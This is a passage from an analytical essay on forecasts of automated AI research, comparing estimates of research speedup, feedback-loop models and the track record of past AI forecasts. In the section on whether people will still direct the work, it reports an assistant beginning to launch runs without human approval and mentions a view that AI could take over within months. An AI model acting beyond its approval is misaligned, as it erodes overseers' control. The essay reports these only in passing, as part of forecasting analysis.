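| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
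| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on the same few months of data from one company. The last method also relies on a small, unusual part of the original forecast. It keeps only the runs that match the speedup Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report, which was that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. When the group also required the runs to match a lower estimate for May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

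Such a surprising measurement could also be wrong. Suppose the chance of so large a speedup was 4%, and a study like METR's would always detect one but would also report one in 10% of cases where there was none. After a positive report, the chance that the speedup was real would be only about 29%. But this calculation relies too heavily on the August forecast, since the same group had already found several of its earlier forecasts too slow. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change their main conclusions.

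OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but warned that it might fail. Jack Clark of Anthropic has estimated a 60% chance that AI research will happen without human involvement by the end of 2028. A METR research note, archived by Longterm Wiki in February 2026, used a deliberately simple model of task automation to predict that AI would be doing about 99% of AI research around 2032.

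In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Several of these forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's report, so their agreement is not independent support for the report.

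OpenAI's target gives its staff something to aim for and may attract investors and recruits, but unlike a forecast, it has no probability attached. It can still be informative, because a company that misses its own target by years has probably misjudged how difficult the work is.

### How much faster, and for how long

The doubling threshold in Anthropic's safety policy comes closest to an official test of acceleration. As Cotra explains, the version in force since July 2026 compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It also requires that the speedup is plausibly due to AI rather than more computing power or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The requirement about the cause is hard to settle because people with the same data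 can disagree about what is plausible.

A speedup of that size wouldn't show that progress was compounding. In the first version of a post on METR's report, Davidson (2026) estimated that full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even without a feedback loop strong enough to keep accelerating it. A company's progress could therefore triple in speed and then stay at that pace for years. A second year of measurement is important for telling whether progress is still accelerating.

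In 2025 Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research, with a fixed supply of chips. They varied the initial speedup, the returns parameter and the distance to the limits of software efficiency. They estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into the same period.

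These percentages apply only if full automation happens. If we accept Clark's 60% for automation by the end of 2028, and treat it as the same milestone, the chance that automation arrives by then and leads to at least a threefold compression is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The corresponding chance for a tenfold compression is 12%.

METR's report has since made Davidson moderately more confident that progress will accelerate after automation. The later version of the post, *Updates from METR report* (2026), divides the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, this labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He thinks the evidence has greatly strengthened the case for the first step but hardly changed the case for the second, because a shortage of experiments could still limit progress to several times today's pace. He finds the case for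 the third slightly stronger, since some of the recent speedup seems to have come from improvements being easier to find than expected. He concludes that the outcome "could still go either way".

Within six days, Davidson also softened a claim that Anthropic's progress had ruled out strong theories of computing bottlenecks, which predict that extra labour will barely help unless computing power also grows faster. In the later version, that progress only counts against the most extreme of these theories. The change was sensible, because R&D compute may have grown faster too.

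Cotra calculated that if the acceleration kept compounding at its apparent rate, superintelligence would arrive within a year. She called this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that gains in AI ability will keep producing enough extra research to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress, which a year or so of data from one company can't establish.

Forecasters can learn more from each other by agreeing in advance on what would change their minds. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute that tried this. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, considered several hypothetical test results. For each result, they estimated the chance that automated research would lead to rapid acceleration and large effects on society.

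Such conditional forecasts help show where forecasters disagree. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will soon pass a difficult test of research skill, but only one expects acceleration to follow. Data on what happens inside companies after AI passes the test might settle their dispute, but another benchmark won't. Eighteen people are too few to represent either experts or superforecasters, so the pilot is more useful as a model for later studies than as a source of probabilities.

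### Whether people will still direct the work

Most forecasts predict AI's abilities rather than how much companies will let it do. The kind of automated researcher OpenAI wants could still work on problems that people chose. A company might also let AI make decisions before it is better at them than people, because human approval is too slow. In the virtual-cell campaign, the assistant began launching runs without approval on day 21, though people still set its direction.

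People could also choose to slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody does so deliberately, but they also call for a deliberate slowdown. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace, and has also called for a pause. If governments or companies agreed to one, forecasts for 2027 would fail without showing that the forecasters had misjudged the technology. Question writers should therefore state in advance whether a pause counts as "no" or cancels the bet.

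Mowshowitz also separates the date when people stop taking part in AI research from the date when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These dates could be years apart, because people could still shut down an automated laboratory. Company records of who approved each experiment would provide evidence about the first date but very little about the second.

### How good past forecasts were

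Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. It found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months would have been fairly accurate as a forecast over 6 to 18 months.

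| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
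| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most other people's. He attributes many of his errors to expecting progress to slow towards its pre-2024 trend. He also misread the early scores. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a small gain at a low score can reflect rapid improvement.

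Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on economic growth and employment by now. Shorter-range forecasts have also been more accurate. Epoch AI compared predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a test of computer security skills, the median was 62% and the actual score was 82%.

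This record gives some reason to expect earlier dates for tests of what AI can do. It's a weaker guide to feedback loops, because benchmark scores can rise quickly with little help from AI, as they did when reasoning models arrived. Revenue is evidence that customers find AI useful, but not that AI makes the next model cheaper to develop. A forecaster who was too cautious about benchmark scores and revenue could still be too optimistic about the returns parameter.

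Measures of progress against the *AI 2027* scenario have differed widely. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but they estimated that AI's help to research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that date. By September, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion, above the $38 billion the scenario gave the leading company. In November, the forecasting group concluded from METR's report that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

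AI's help to researchers may have risen from far behind the scenario to ahead of it in nine months, but the two estimates came from different methods, and neither measured productivity directly. Forecasters can clearly settle a benchmark forecast at its deadline, but they may still disagree about the size of an acceleration a year after it happened.

### Where Lifland's and Tadepalli's forecasts part

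Much of the dispute over 2027 is about how much more productive AI makes researchers today. In an earlier analysis, Tadepalli found that a labour uplift of 7 could explain a speedup of about 1.6 from AI, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. He now considers an uplift of 7 implausible.

Tadepalli's argument uses Greenblatt's formula to convert labour into computing power. Under this formula, multiplying labour by seven is worth as much as multiplying R&D compute by 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 10.8. If Anthropic's researchers were seven times as productive with AI, the company should prefer losing 91% of its computing power for experiments to losing its best models. By a similar calculation, it should prefer firing 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree with either statement.

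OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the best current models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall AI progress only 10–12% faster.

The August model shows how much this matters for dates. The table keeps Kokotajlo's final speedup of 20 and starts every case in mid-August 2026:

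| Speedup today | Automation if the gain doubles every 5 months | If it doubles every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | April 2027 | January 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | March 2030 |
| 1.3 | February 2029 | August 2031 |

Lowering only the assumed speedup today, from 7 to 1.3, delays the date by nearly two years, from one consistent with the 2027 forecasts to one consistent with the sceptics' views. Both dates are rough, because the model is about coding and AI probably helps less with research as a whole. If the speedup grew more slowly, the gap between the two dates would widen.

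The figure of 1.3 is probably too low, though, because OpenAI's researchers compared the latest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made them 1.5 times as productive, their total uplift would be about 2, which is Kokotajlo's August estimate for coding. Anthropic may also get more help from its models than OpenAI does. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is higher than 1.3, but not that it's close to 7.

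If the uplift is lower, other factors must explain more of Anthropic's acceleration, and Tadepalli attributes much of it to R&D compute. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling R&D compute relative to its previous trend would make AI progress 1.24 times as fast. Adding an uplift of 1.3 brings this to about 1.4 times, which matches METR's estimate based on models from all developers but is well below the 1.9 for Anthropic alone.

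Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which he had stopped counting as a leading developer. Its Gemini 4 models have caught up on public tests, even though its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If AI's help to researchers now determined which company led, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. But DeepMind's unreleased models may still trail, and a company can also catch up in other ways, such as spending more on chips.

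Even if the two sides agreed about today's uplift, they could still disagree about superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's model, an AI that surpasses human AI researchers then masters other kinds of work largely by doing more AI research. Many people who expect slower progress think this step also needs data from outside AI research, which could take much longer to collect. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it in depth, and he notes that METR's report has no evidence for or against it.

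Anthropic could narrow the dispute over uplift with little effort by asking its researchers every few months how much of their computing power they would give up to keep AI rather than work without it. An answer of 90% would make the case for 2027 much stronger. If the answer were only 40%, the formula would imply an uplift of about 1.5, and the forecasters would need another explanation for most of the acceleration.
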